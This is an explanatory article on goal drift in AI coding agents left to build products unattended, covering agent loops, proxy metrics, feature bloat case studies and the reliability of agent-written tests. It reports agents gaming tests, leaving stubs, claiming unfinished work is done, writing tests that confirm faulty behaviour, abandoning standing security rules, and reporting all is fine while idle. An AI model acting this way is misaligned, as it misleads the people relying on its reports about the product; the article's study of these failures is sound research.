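# Goal drift in AI agents that build products for weeks without anyone reviewing their priorities

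## What unattended product-building agents do, and what goal drift means

An AI coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files and write and run programs. Most people give an agent one job at a time, such as fixing a bug or adding a button. Since 2025 some developers have also let agents work on a whole product for days or weeks and decide at each step what to build next. An *unattended agent* runs for hours to weeks without a person approving its individual decisions.

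*Goal drift* is an agent's growing departure from the goal that a person gave it. In product building, the worry is that the agent shifts from making a working, coherent product to increasing whatever is easy to count, such as features, pages, passed tests, or commits (saved changes to the code). A bloated and broken product is only weak evidence of drift, because an agent that has a badly written goal or lacks the skill for the job can produce the same mess without drifting.

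### One turn of the agent loop

A language model works within a context window, the text it can consider at once. When a session (one continuous run of the model) ends, the agent loses anything in the window that it hasn't saved to a file. The *harness*, the software around the model, starts the sessions, supplies tools and instructions, and stores the work. A long project is therefore a repeated cycle of sessions that pass information to one another through files.

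The software engineer Geoffrey Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, published the instructions for one such loop, which he used to build a new programming language named CURSED. One turn goes roughly like this:

1. The agent reads the specifications (files that describe the intended product), the existing code and a to-do list.
2. It picks the most important item on the list.
3. It searches the code to make sure that the item does not exist already, and then writes it.
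4. It runs the tests for the part it changed. These tests act as a *gate*, an automatic check that a change must pass before it counts as accepted.
5. When the tests pass, it updates the to-do list and sends the change to the repository, the project's store of code and past versions. Teams that develop changes on separate copies would merge the change into the main version at this point.
6. The harness starts again with the same instructions.

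In his prompt, Huntley also tells the agent to assign a new version number as soon as the build and tests run without errors, so no person has to approve a version either.

The agent writes the to-do list that carries its priorities from one session to the next. Huntley's planning prompt has the agent compare the code with the specifications and list the work in order of priority. If a library module has no specification, the agent writes one, so it helps set the standard for its own later work. The gate checks whether the code passes the tests, but none of the six steps checks whether the item was worth building.

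### From the Ralph loop to a built-in command

In its simplest form, Huntley's loop is one line of shell script that endlessly feeds the same prompt file to an agent. Huntley found that results got worse as the context window filled up, so he gave each pass a fresh window, the same specifications and a single item to finish. He named the loop in mid-2025 after Ralph Wiggum, a hapless boy in *The Simpsons*, and PHP Architect's *Introduction to Loop Engineering* (2026) traces the later commercial versions back to it.

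Tool makers took up the idea quickly. Anthropic lists a plugin called *Ralph Loop* that stops a session from ending and feeds the prompt in again, leaving the files and their history in place. The plugin's page shows about 197,000 installs. OpenAI added a `/goal` command to its coding agent Codex on 30 April 2026. The developer Simon Willison (2026) described it as OpenAI's own version of the Ralph loop in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*. The command became generally available on 21 May, according to Vaughan (2026) in *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem*, and Anthropic's Claude Code gained a command of the same name that month.

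A goal command lets the user type a condition and leave. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that in Claude Code, a second, smaller model reads the condition and the conversation after each turn and decides whether the condition is met, not yet met, or impossible. This second model cannot run commands or open files, so it can judge only what the working agent has displayed. Anthropic therefore recommends a measurable end state, such as a test result, a file count or an empty queue.

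OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* gives similar advice, with "Improve performance" as its example of a weak goal. The strong version is to get p95 latency (the time within which 95% of requests finish) below 120 milliseconds on a named benchmark while the correctness tests keep passing. The guide advises against using a goal when the finish line is vague.

This is sensible for a bounded job but hard to apply to a whole product, because no test result corresponds to "an app that customers find useful". Anyone who uses a goal command to build a product has to either leave the condition vague or replace it with something countable. Both choices can make the product worse even if the agent's goal never drifts.

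### What people stop reviewing

In a human software team, a code reviewer reads a colleague's change before it enters the product and looks for errors and poor design. A product manager finds out what users need, decides what the team builds next and what it leaves out, and checks after release whether the new feature helped.

Someone who hands this work to an agent can stop reviewing the code and rely on the gate. They can also stop reviewing the released result, so that they no longer use the product themselves or read users' complaints. And they can stop reviewing the priorities. *Priority review* is a person's check of whether the work chosen is the right work. A person can easily keep some of these kinds of review and drop others. For example, a founder who cannot read code may still open the app every morning and reorder the to-do list, while an engineer may approve every line of a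 feature without checking whether anyone needs it.

Huntley supervises his agent closely, although he is now known for hands-off development. He lets the agent pick the next item and reports that language models are surprisingly good at this, but he also watches the to-do list "like a hawk". He has thrown the list away several times and had the agent write a new one, and he checks the agent's output for bad habits so that he can amend the prompt. CURSED was thus a long run with a good deal of priority review, so it is not evidence of how an agent behaves when that review stops. Huntley himself rejects the claim that a tool can do all the work without an engineer.

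### Goal drift, proxies and Goodhart's law

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time, and research on goal drift in language models mostly uses this definition. An earlier version of the paper, a *Technical Report* (2025), gives the example of a coding agent that is told to change only certain files and obeys at first, but gradually starts changing files in forbidden directories. The researchers judge drift by behaviour alone and make no claim about what happens inside the model. In this sense, saying that an agent "pursues" bookings or pages describes a pattern in the tasks it picks.

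Goal drift is a change over time, so an agent that was off course in its first hour and stayed equally off course for a month has not drifted.

An agent can also change its plan without drifting from its goal. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 108 browser games from written specifications, with median build times between 2.6 and 7.9 hours depending on the model. A language model then judged whether sampled operations from each quarter of the work logs still served the task and whether they followed the agent's initial plan. On the largest games, all of the sampled operations by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol served the task, but the share that followed its plan fell from 100% at the start to 91.4% in the last quarter. Most of the unplanned work covered additions approved after the agent wrote the plan, and the paper counts this as adaptation.

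A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what someone wants. For example, page count can stand in for usefulness, and passed tests can stand in for a product that works. Nobody can manage a large project without proxies, and many of them are fairly good at first. But according to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. A call centre that pays its staff per call will get many short calls that leave the callers' problems unsolved.

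Huntley had a similar problem with Claude, which tended to write placeholder functions that compile but do little. He had to forbid them in capital letters. His explanation, a plausible guess, is that training had rewarded code that compiles.

The game benchmark shows how far a proxy can be from the real aim. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same on functional tests, 59.8 and 59.4 out of 100. But when people played the games blind and voted, GPT-6 Astra had an expected win rate of 69% against an average opponent, and Kimi K3 had 26%. Someone who watched only the functional score would have rated the two models about equal. Kimi K3 had spent 63.5% of its debugging on type checks and isolated unit tests, which can pass even if the game never draws a frame. The benchmark measured the gap between test scores and players' votes at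 only one point in time, so it does not show that the pressure to pass tests widened that gap.

### Three explanations of one bad outcome

Suppose a hair salon owner asks an agent to build an app where clients can book appointments, then leaves the agent alone for four weeks. She comes back to an app with eighty pages, including a style gallery, a blog and a loyalty scheme. All the tests pass, but many bookings fail because the app lets two clients take the same slot.

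The agent may have drifted. In the first week it put booking faults ahead of everything else. Then ideas for pages began to pile up in the to-do list, and each session started from the list the previous one had left. By the fourth week, a report of double bookings ranked far below a plan for a second gallery.

The goal itself may have been poor. The owner had asked for "a complete, professional booking site" and told the agent to keep going, and from the first day the agent assumed that more pages made the site more complete. It was still making the same kinds of choices in week four. This case is easy to mistake for drift because the product gets steadily worse, even though the agent keeps pursuing the same goal.

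The agent may instead have lacked the skill to fix the double-booking fault. In that case, the fault stayed at the top of the list all month and the agent kept trying to repair it, but each repair passed the agent's own tests and then failed when two real clients pressed the button at the same time. The agent added more pages because it was able to build them.

The finished app looks the same in all three cases. The record of what the agent chose, and when, does not.

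| Explanation | First week | Fourth week | Fresh agent with the original prompt, the first week's code and no notes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Booking faults come first | New pages come first | Puts booking first and repairs it | Restore the goal and clean up the notes |
| Poor goal | New pages come first | New pages come first | Adds pages again | Rewrite the goal |
| Lack of skill | Agent tries to repair booking and fails | Agent tries to repair booking and fails | Tries to repair booking and fails | Use a more capable model, better tests or smaller tasks |

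Huntley gives a real example of a poor goal. About a month into CURSED, he noticed that his specification for the lexer, the part of a compiler that splits program text into words and symbols, defined one keyword twice for two opposing purposes. The agent had wasted a lot of time on the contradiction. The fault had been in the instructions from the start, though an observer would have seen weeks of erratic work and might well have called it drift.

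Counting broken rules is not always enough to tell drift from lack of skill. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models released in 2025 a series of 12 coding requests and one standing rule, such as to write login credentials directly into the code for convenience in testing. In some runs, comments in the code argued against the rule. In runs without such comments, two of the models still broke the credentials rule more often as the series went on. A separate model that looked only for violations the agent had explicitly planned did not confirm this increase, and Saebo and colleagues suggest that the agents may simply have failed to follow the rule. When comments did argue against a rule, both the count and the check for planned violations could find drift. GPT-5 mini, told to favour speed over repeated security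 checks, went from no planned violations at the start to 100% by the ninth request.

The explanations can also contribute to each other. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) warns that the ambiguity of a prompt with missing constraints may leave an agent open to drift, so a poor goal can cause drift. Lack of skill could too, since an agent that keeps failing at bookings may turn more and more to pages because they get through the gate.

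A reviewer who sees one commit at a time would miss the salon's problem, because it lies in the order of the work. A gallery page, for example, is a reasonable thing for a salon to have. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that goal drift in general is hard to catch as it happens because it emerges gradually from actions that each seem plausible on their own.

### How long agents can work, and why length is not drift

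A harness can restart an agent for as long as someone pays for it, so how long a loop runs reveals little about the agent's ability. The usual measure of ability is the *time horizon* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines the 50% time horizon as the human completion time of software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. A horizon of one week means that the model succeeds about half the time on work that would take a person a week, though the model itself may need far less time, or more.

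METR published its newest measurement, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand, taken from the news outlet The Information. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes how far such numbers apply to ordinary work. He argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show models finishing only much shorter tasks in real work, which is messier than benchmarks.

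Even an exact time horizon would not measure drift, because the evaluator picks the task and the agent never has to decide whether it is worth a week. METR's update did include some work that requires judgment, and the models did badly on it. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a Newsroom America report relaying MIT Technology Review, says METR staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful. If that weakness extends to products, an agent could choose poor priorities from its first day through lack of skill, and a longer time horizon on coding tasks would not fix that.

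The experiments also include drift in a short run and long runs with little drift. GPT-5 mini abandoned its rule within nine short requests, under pressure from comments in the code. The agents in the game benchmark typically made around a thousand model calls per game, and between 96% and 100% of their sampled operations still served the task. On the largest games, Kimi K3 scored lower in the first quarter of its runs (84.5%) than in the last (96.2%), the reverse of drift. These agents mostly stayed on the task but still fell well short of completing it, with a best functional score of only 64.7 out of 100.

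That result is encouraging about forgetting, but it is weaker evidence about priorities. Each agent in the benchmark started with a specification of 2,500 to 5,100 words that settled what to build, and the reviewing model judged each operation separately. The salon's agent might also have scored close to 100% by that standard, since each of its eighty pages was in some sense work on the salon's app.

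## How an agent chooses its next task

An agent with a complete specification can take its next task from that document. When everything in the specification is done, or if nobody wrote one, many loops have the model choose the task. In *An AI Builds a Doom Clone While You Sleep*, the agent works through tickets, which are written requests for a change. It handles tickets from people first, but when fewer than three remain, it invents its own. The list is never empty, so the agent never reaches a point where the game counts as finished.

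### Why the loop favours additions

A prompt such as "What should be added next?" restricts the answer to additions. For the salon's booking app, a sensible person might instead suggest rewriting the booking code, removing the blog, or doing nothing until a few clients have tried the app.

"What should be done next?" is a better question, but the rest of the loop still favours adding features, because it is clear when a new feature is finished. It has a description, tests that pass once the code exists, something new on the screen and a line in the log.

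*Refactoring* means reorganising code without changing what the program does. The same tests pass before and after, so the gate rejects a refactoring that goes wrong but doesn't separate valuable ones from pointless ones. Deleting a feature is even harder to get through the gate, because the feature's tests then fail and the agent has to delete them too, which looks much like cheating. Waiting produces no commit, and an abandoned idea leaves at most an unused branch.

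An agent that mostly picks work the loop can accept and record will mostly add to the product, even if the person who set it up would prefer a smaller one.

### Nineteen features for a retry library

A developer ran almost exactly this loop and described the result in *Nineteen Features, Zero Architecture*. His small script ran OpenAI's Codex repeatedly on a retry library, which is code that other programs use to repeat a failed operation, such as a request to a busy server. He chose one because it has room for many legitimate features, such as a fixed delay between attempts, a delay that grows each time, or a "circuit breaker" that stops trying after repeated failures.

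In each iteration, Codex chose the next feature, wrote a specification for it, and then wrote the code and tests. The script merged the branch into the main version if the tests passed, or discarded it and carried on if they failed, and no person took part in any of these decisions.

Codex completed nineteen of the twenty planned features, and the developer attributes the missing one to an off-by-one error. The figures looked healthy. The tests ran about 80% of the lines of code and nearly 75% of the branches, the alternative paths a program can take at each decision. Functions averaged just under three lines, and there was fourteen times as much test code as product code.

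The design was much worse than the figures. Codex had attached every feature directly to one central class, a unit of code that bundles data with functions. Other programs create a retry policy by calling the class's constructor, and the longest version took 13 parameters. Six were different lists of "observers", pieces of code that run when a retry happens. The class also had many other constructors for different combinations of parameters, and an automatic inspection tool found a fast-growing number of unused parameters.

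Some of the tests checked nothing. A test normally contains an assertion, a line that compares what the program did with what it should have done. The developer shows one test from the suite that has no assertion. It sets a time limit of 25 milliseconds and runs an empty function, which finishes almost instantly, so the test would pass even if the time limit had no effect. The test still raises the coverage figure because it runs the lines that set the limit. The developer implies that the suite contains many such tests but does not count them.

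He thinks each step was reasonable on its own. Feature 7 was a sensible addition to the code as it stood after feature 6, but nobody asked whether the whole design still made sense. He believes a human reviewer would have noticed the overgrown class around the third or fourth iteration and split it up. Codex never did, because every iteration began with the question of what to add. He also doubts that feeding the inspection tool's warnings back to Codex would have helped much, since the problem was the coherence of the design.

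He calls the test unfair because he had deliberately removed every check that a real team would have. The library was also usable, though limited. The test was one run with one model and no comparison, so it cannot separate the effect of the question from Codex's usual coding habits.

### The ruler that stayed on the list

The retry experiment also doesn't show what Codex would have done with a list of competing tasks. In *How my dev machine built 1,111 word-processing features*, Schillace, a founder of the online word processor Writely, describes running an agent that had such a list. The agent worked in a loop for 39 days to build a copy of Microsoft Word, making 3,706 commits over 565 sessions.

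After 534 sessions, the harness had counted 1,111 finished features. Schillace found that many were obscure properties of the Word file format, which the agent had handled one at a time and counted as separate features. The ruler at the top of the page, which sets the margins, had been on the list of candidates for 22 sessions in a row, but the agent had never picked it, and after 25 days there was no ruler code.

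Schillace explains that the file properties were always available, passed review and raised the counter, while the ruler was vaguely defined, hard and might have failed. He calls this a priority inversion and does not blame the model, which he says did what he asked. It is a case of Goodhart's law in the choice of tasks. Maintenance also suffered, with releases to the test site overdue for a hundred sessions. The agent kept writing tests for code that already worked, until the ratio of test code to product code reached 4 to 1, against a target of 2 to 1.

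Schillace infers the agent's reasons from what it picked. But the ruler was on the list the whole time, so the agent had not simply failed to think of it.

### What the model itself contributes

Models may favor additions even when a loop does not count them. Psychologists have found that people asked to improve something tend to add parts rather than remove them. *More is More* (Santagata and De Nobili, 2024) tested language models for the same habit. In one task, a model had to make two Lego towers, one of five bricks and one of four, the same height. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added a brick in all 1,000 answers, but Llama 3.1 70B removed one in 98.1% of its valid answers. The habit varied greatly between the models tested, all of which are now old, and solving a Lego puzzle is very different from building a product.

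Studies of real code give this some support. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) compared pull requests by agents and by people on GitHub, where a pull request is a proposed change to a project. People's pull requests removed more code, and the gap between people and agents was larger for deletions than for additions. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at agents' attempts to make programs faster. Deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in the fixes that projects accepted and 15% in those they rejected. Reviewers may prefer fixes that replace code to fixes that add more, and a loop that merges whatever passes its tests has no reviewer to apply that preference. But neither study shows what agents choose to work on, because a pull request usually starts from a task that a person set.

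There is better evidence that agents make changes when none are needed. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 reports of bugs that someone had already fixed, so the right response was to leave the program alone. The five models changed it in 35% to 65% of cases, sometimes after confirming that the bug was gone. The researchers suspect that training is the cause, because most training tasks require a change. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) found that unnecessary protective code was widespread among eight models. In *The Coming Loop*, a programmer says that each iteration of a loop adds another small defence against failure, so the program looks sturdier while people understand it less and less.

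Agents also rarely abandon existing work. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave five agents a coding task and another agent's attempt at it, which looked finished but was faulty. The agents could have discarded the attempt and started again, but none did. In failed runs they kept 86% to 99% of the earlier agent's lines. Yet when the same agents started from scratch, they passed most of the tests that the faulty attempt had failed. Keeping most of the code was often reasonable, because the typical attempt already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. The agents' mistake was leaving the remaining faults in place. In most failed runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start.

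Some agents drift into inactivity instead. *When Agent Loops Stop Moving* describes an agent that ran a hackathon project by itself, waking at intervals to build, commit and read the forum. At first it added features, but later it only checked for replies, reported that everything was fine and stopped. It could do this because the loop allowed "nothing urgent" as a result. Agents may tend to take the easiest step their loop allows, which in a product loop is usually a small addition.

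### Agents with a pipeline and agents with no goal

In *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, the software engineer Ou (2026) compared agents in several arrangements, beginning with a pipeline of four roles. A Strategist proposed goals, an Executor wrote the code, a Tester checked it and a Documenter kept notes. The Strategist then set new goals based on the outcome.

Ou let the pipeline run for a week, and the work gradually became trivial. Early rounds made real contributions, but later ones changed the format of a log, renamed a variable or handled an error that could never occur. Commits kept coming after the product had more or less stopped developing. The Strategist never proposed changing the basic design, such as moving a product built to run on one computer to the cloud.

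Ou blames the pipeline, which required every round to end in code that was ready to merge. An agent had no way to propose a three-week pause to rethink the design. He uses the organisation theorist James March's distinction between *exploitation*, improving what already works, and *exploration*, trying something that may fail. The pipeline rewarded only exploitation. The agent's choices did change over time in this run, which makes it a better candidate for goal drift than the retry library. But the Strategist may simply have run out of worthwhile ideas that fitted the existing design.

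Ou then removed the Documenter and the Tester. After about 500 iterations, the program grew to 60,000 or 70,000 lines. The Strategist then judged it too big and ordered a large refactoring, so agents do sometimes choose to refactor. But by then the job was too much for the Executor, and the application stopped working completely. Later rounds only partly repaired it.

In the last arrangement, a single agent was given an empty computer and told to decide for itself what to do for 42 rounds. Claude built Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. Codex built a to-do app. Ou restarted the experiment several times and got the same two themes each time. By the end, neither program was maintainable, because Claude had put everything in one file of tens of thousands of lines and Codex had created tangled dependencies.

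*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) reports similarly stable habits in 18 short runs with six models. GPT-5 and o3 set themselves projects in every run, while Claude Opus 4.1 always turned to questions about its own nature. Nobody had given these agents a goal, so they could not drift from one, but their habits suggest what agents may do when a goal is too vague to determine the next task.

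In Ou's experiment, a rule of thumb greatly changed what Claude chose to work on. He ran Claude twice from the same starting point, once without guidance and once with a rule to spend about 80% of its effort consolidating existing work and 20% exploring. Without the rule, Claude kept adding shallow features, such as another display mode or a statistics panel. With it, Claude built on its earlier work in each round and moved the simulation into more advanced mathematics.

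Ou acknowledges that his results have limits. He used one kind of environment and one version of each model, and he did not systematically control the setting for how random a model's output is. An agent given a computer with a terminal is also more likely to choose programming. He gives no measure of quality for the two guided and unguided runs, so the contrast between "depth" and "sprawl" is his own interpretation.

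### Amplitude's queue of opportunities

A harness can supply a model with evidence about the product instead of prompting it for ideas. Amplitude's *What I Learned Pointing a Ralph Loop at My Product* describes how Eric Carlson, the analytics company's chief AI architect, tried this for a week on an app for planning backcountry trips. He set broad goals, such as examining competitors and making planning fun, and decided not to send any further prompts.

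Claude Code built the next item in a queue, then opened the ski app in a browser and recorded itself using the new feature. The queue came from Opportunity Finder, an experimental Amplitude tool that analysed user behaviour and competing apps and wrote each item as a problem, a proposed solution and the evidence for it. The agent also added telemetry, code that records how people use the app, so each new feature produced evidence for the next ranking of the queue. Carlson thinks the queue mattered most. Without one, he writes, the agent's choices drift towards whatever the model already associates with ski apps.

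The app gained 102 features in a week, including a simulation of how an avalanche would run down a canyon and a model that predicts where mushrooms will grow. Carlson had not asked for the mushroom model but says he was delighted with it.

This is the most favourable account of an agent that finds its own work, but it comes from a company writing about its own tool. The app had few real users, and most of the behaviour in the rankings came from the agent's own test visits. Such visits can show whether the buttons on the mushroom map work, but not whether skiers want the map. A recording of the avalanche simulation also cannot show that the predicted path is right. Carlson does not say which of the 102 features real users adopted.

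He merged changes by hand for much of the week, and by the end he let only narrow categories, such as small interface additions, merge without him. He says that deciding which opportunities were worth pursuing became one of his main concerns.

Another approach is to let reviewers reject changes. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev et al., 2026) describes Hope, an agent that by August 2026 had spent 161 days choosing and making changes to its own code. A panel of models reviews the changes, and Hope's standing rules require a justification for every module. The panel's recent rejection rate was 63.5%, but the code had still reached about 176,000 lines. The paper does not report how many changes removed anything, so it is hard to tell whether the rule kept the code small.

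### How the feature count can rise while the product stalls

Carlson's recordings show that each of the 102 features worked when the agent finished it, but not how many still worked at the end of the week, which could have been far fewer.

Suppose that every new feature works at first, that each addition breaks 2% of the features that worked before it, and that the agent never repairs anything. Let W(n) be the number of working features after n additions, with W(0) = 0. Then

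W(n) = 0.98 × W(n − 1) + 1

and therefore

W(n) = (1 − 0.98^n) / 0.02

| Features added | Features that work | Broken features |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 16 | 3 |
| 50 | 32 | 18 |
| 100 | 43 | 57 |
| 200 | 49 | 151 |

Each new feature breaks 2% of the working ones, so the number of working features never passes 50. At 50, each addition breaks one feature for the one it adds. The total feature count, which includes broken features, keeps rising at the same speed as before.

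The ceiling depends on the assumption that the damage grows with the product. A breakage rate of 1% would raise the ceiling to 100, and a rate of 5% would lower it to 20. If each addition broke the same fraction of one feature regardless of the product's size, there would be no ceiling. The rate may also vary. Good tests would stop much of the damage before the merge, while running every feature through one class would probably make it worse.

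Suppose instead that the agent fixes whatever an addition has broken before it adds anything else, and that each repair takes one turn, like an addition, and breaks nothing. The agent then needs 199 turns to reach 100 working features, and it spends 99 of those turns on repairs. An agent that spends all 199 turns on additions has 199 features, of which 49 work. The agent that makes repairs has about twice as many working features, but anyone who compares the two by total features will prefer the other one.

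Repairs also take up more of the work as the product grows. Each new feature requires one repair when the product has 50 working features and two when it has 100.

### Drift or a badly written prompt?

One possible objection is that the people who wrote the prompts caused all of this, because an agent asked for another feature twenty times will add many features. That is true of the retry library. Codex got the same question in every iteration and answered it the same way each time, so the problem was a poor goal, not drift.

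Much the same seems true of Schillace's word processor, where the harness gave equal credit for file properties and a ruler. Lack of skill may also have contributed, but the agent never tried to build the ruler, so nobody knows whether it could have.

Ou's week-long pipeline is harder to classify. One test would be to give a fresh Strategist the final code but none of the earlier notes. If it proposed something substantial, that would suggest drift, but Ou does not report such a test.

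A better prompt can help a lot, as Ou's 80/20 rule suggests. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this more carefully with their reports of bugs that no longer existed. Given only the report, GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 60.5% of cases. Explicitly telling it to edit the code cut that rate to 36.5%, while telling it to reproduce the bug first, and to make no change if there was nothing to fix, raised the rate to 88.5%. The instruction to reproduce the bug did not help without the permission to make no change.

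But the improved prompt made the agent more reluctant to act in general, without making it better at judging when to act. On bugs that an earlier agent had fixed badly, where the code did need a change, GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left the code alone in 77.3% of cases when given only the bug report, and in 93.6% with the improved prompt. More reasoning time made no significant difference on the bugs that no longer existed. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may have better judgement. A bug report at least gives the agent something definite to check, whereas an agent building a whole product has no test that would show the product needs nothing more.

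## How an agent checks its own work

In a loop like Huntley's, a task counts as finished once its tests pass, and the agent usually writes those tests itself. The reliability of the tests therefore depends on how well the agent understood the task.

### From passing tests to a task marked as done

For example, the agent building the salon's app reads that two clients must not get the same slot and takes this to mean that the app should refuse a slot that is already in the database. It writes code that looks up the slot and saves the booking if the slot is free. Then it writes a test based on the same understanding. The test books ten o'clock, tries to book it again and checks that the app refuses. The test passes, the gate accepts the change, and the agent ticks the item off the to-do list.

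The code still fails when two clients press the button at the same moment, because both lookups can happen before the app saves either booking. The agent didn't think of this case when it wrote the code, so it didn't think of it when it wrote the test either. The passing test shows only that the code does what the agent intended.

In the next session, the agent sees the double-booking task marked as done and moves on to the gallery. It may still put bookings first and be relying on a false record, even though the switch looks like goal drift from outside.

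A false record can arise in several ways:

| What went wrong | Example in the salon's app |
|---|---|
| Honest error | The agent overlooks simultaneous bookings in both the code and the test |
| Weak test | The code gets ordinary bookings wrong, but the test checks only that the page loads |
| Stub (a placeholder that does no real work) | The cancel function replies "cancelled" and leaves the booking in place |
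| Premature claim | The agent reports that the booking page works without having opened it |
| Gaming | The agent makes the code return the exact answers that the test expects |

All five can produce the same clean test report. Gaming is the closest to Goodhart's law because it is the only one in which the agent works towards the test result instead of the product. The agent can make the other four mistakes from its first day, without changing what it works towards.

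### Line coverage and mutation testing

*Line coverage* is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. It reveals code that the tests never reach, but a line can run without any test checking the result.

*Mutation testing* measures how well the tests check the code. A tool plants a small fault in the program, such as a changed comparison sign, and runs the tests again. If any test fails, the tests have "killed" the faulty version, or *mutant*; otherwise it survives. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

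The following function decides whether a new appointment fits around the existing ones, with times in whole hours:

```python
def can_book(start, end, booked):
    for b_start, b_end in booked:
        if start < b_end and end > b_start:
            return False
    return True

def test_can_book():
    assert can_book(9, 10, [(11, 12)])
    assert not can_book(11, 12, [(11, 12)])
```

The two assertions run every line of the function, so its coverage is 100%. Suppose a tool changes `start < b_end` to `start <= b_end`. The salon can no longer book an appointment that starts just as another ends, but both assertions still pass and the mutant survives. Adding `assert can_book(12, 13, [(11, 12)])` would kill it. A test without assertions, like the one in the retry library, would kill almost no mutants except those that crash the program.

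Recent agents do well on both measures when they test finished code that someone else wrote. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) removed the tests from 240 open-source projects and had Claude Code, Codex and Cursor write new ones. On average, the agents' tests covered more lines and killed more mutants than the original human tests. The lead was smaller on larger projects, and on those with 5,000 to 10,000 lines, Codex's tests only roughly matched the human ones. Much of the lead came from the number of tests. Claude Code typically wrote over seven times as many tests as people had, but each covered 2.2 lines, compared with 8.5 for a human test.

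Pasternak and colleagues also examined the logs of 675 runs by Codex. They found no attempt to measure coverage in 55.7% of the runs, so in those runs Codex learned whether its tests passed but not what they left out. In 11.1%, the final tests contained a faulty standard of correctness. In some of these runs, Codex had recognised that the program's behaviour was wrong and still wrote a test that required it.

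Results were much worse on a harder benchmark, *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), in which agents wrote a full set of tests for each of 165 existing programs from detailed specifications, without seeing the code. The researchers had prepared an average of 74 mutants per program, each of which broke one requirement. Tests by Claude Opus 5 detected 55.5% of the mutants and tests by GPT-6 Astra detected 50.1%, while the other four models stayed below 40%. The two leading models did much better when they had to build the programs from the same specifications, passing about 92% of the reference tests.

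Detecting the surviving mutants often required a combination of inputs that no test had tried. In one program, a command had to accept several files, but the mutant ignored the second one. GPT-5.6 Sol's test supplied only one file, so it did not detect the mutant.

The two studies measured different things. Pasternak and colleagues used mechanical edits, such as swapping a plus for a minus, and compared agents with whatever tests people had already written. Egashira and colleagues designed each mutant to violate a single requirement and used a reference test suite that catches every mutant. An agent building a new product is in a situation closer to the second study, because it has at best a specification and no finished program to examine.

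Tests also need upkeep as a product changes. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found that pull requests made with agents were less likely than human ones to modify or delete existing tests. Over a long run, outdated tests could require behaviour that nobody wants any more.

### When the tests repeat the mistake

An agent that misunderstands a task can build the misunderstanding into both the code and the tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect with five models in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They collected faulty programs that the models had written for short tasks, then had the models write tests both in the conversation that had produced the faulty code and in a new one containing only the task description.

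Tests written from a fresh start, without seeing the code, caught about 25% of the faults, while tests written after the code caught about 14%. Line coverage was between 95% and 99% in both cases, so it did not reflect the difference. Prompting a model that had seen the code to reason step by step or question its own tests generally produced more tests but did not eliminate the difference.

Both detection rates are low partly because Konstantinou and colleagues chose the hardest fault to expose in each task, and because none of the five models was a leading one. But both conditions used the same faults and models, so the difference in detection rates is good evidence that seeing faulty code makes a model's tests worse.

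*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that only 2.98% of the tests that models wrote from faulty code exposed the fault, and many confirmed the faulty behaviour as correct. According to *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), coverage moderately predicts how well tests detect bugs when models write them from correct code, but only weakly when the code is faulty. Written specifications help somewhat, though *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that people still needed to check the tests guided by them.

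### The chance of a hidden fault

Even a fairly good gate will probably miss at least one faulty change in a long run. Suppose that 10% of attempted changes are faulty and the gate misses 40% of those. Then 4% of attempts (0.10 × 0.40) let a fault through. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one hidden fault after 50 attempts is 1 − 0.96^50, or about 87%.

| Faults the gate misses | Attempts that let a fault through | Chance of at least one hidden fault after 50 attempts | Average number of hidden faults |
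|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 64% | 1 |
| 40% | 4% | 87% | 2 |
| 50% | 5% | 92% | 2.5 |
| 86% | 8.6% | 99% | 4.3 |

The 10% fault rate is an assumption. The 40% miss rate is slightly better than the best result in *TestSuiteBench*, where Claude Opus 5's tests missed 44.5% of the planted faults. The last row uses the 86% miss rate of models that wrote tests after faulty code, which is pessimistic because those faults were unusually hard to find.

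If an agent misreads its task, its code and tests can share the same mistake, so its tests miss more faults than independent tests would. Suppose that 60 of 100 faults are slips, such as a wrong sign, and 40 come from misreading the task. Tests by someone with an independent understanding of the task might miss 20% of each kind, or 20 faults in total. The agent's own tests might also miss 20% of the slips (12 faults) but 90% of the misreadings (36 faults), which is a miss rate of 48%, even if both sets of tests have the same coverage.

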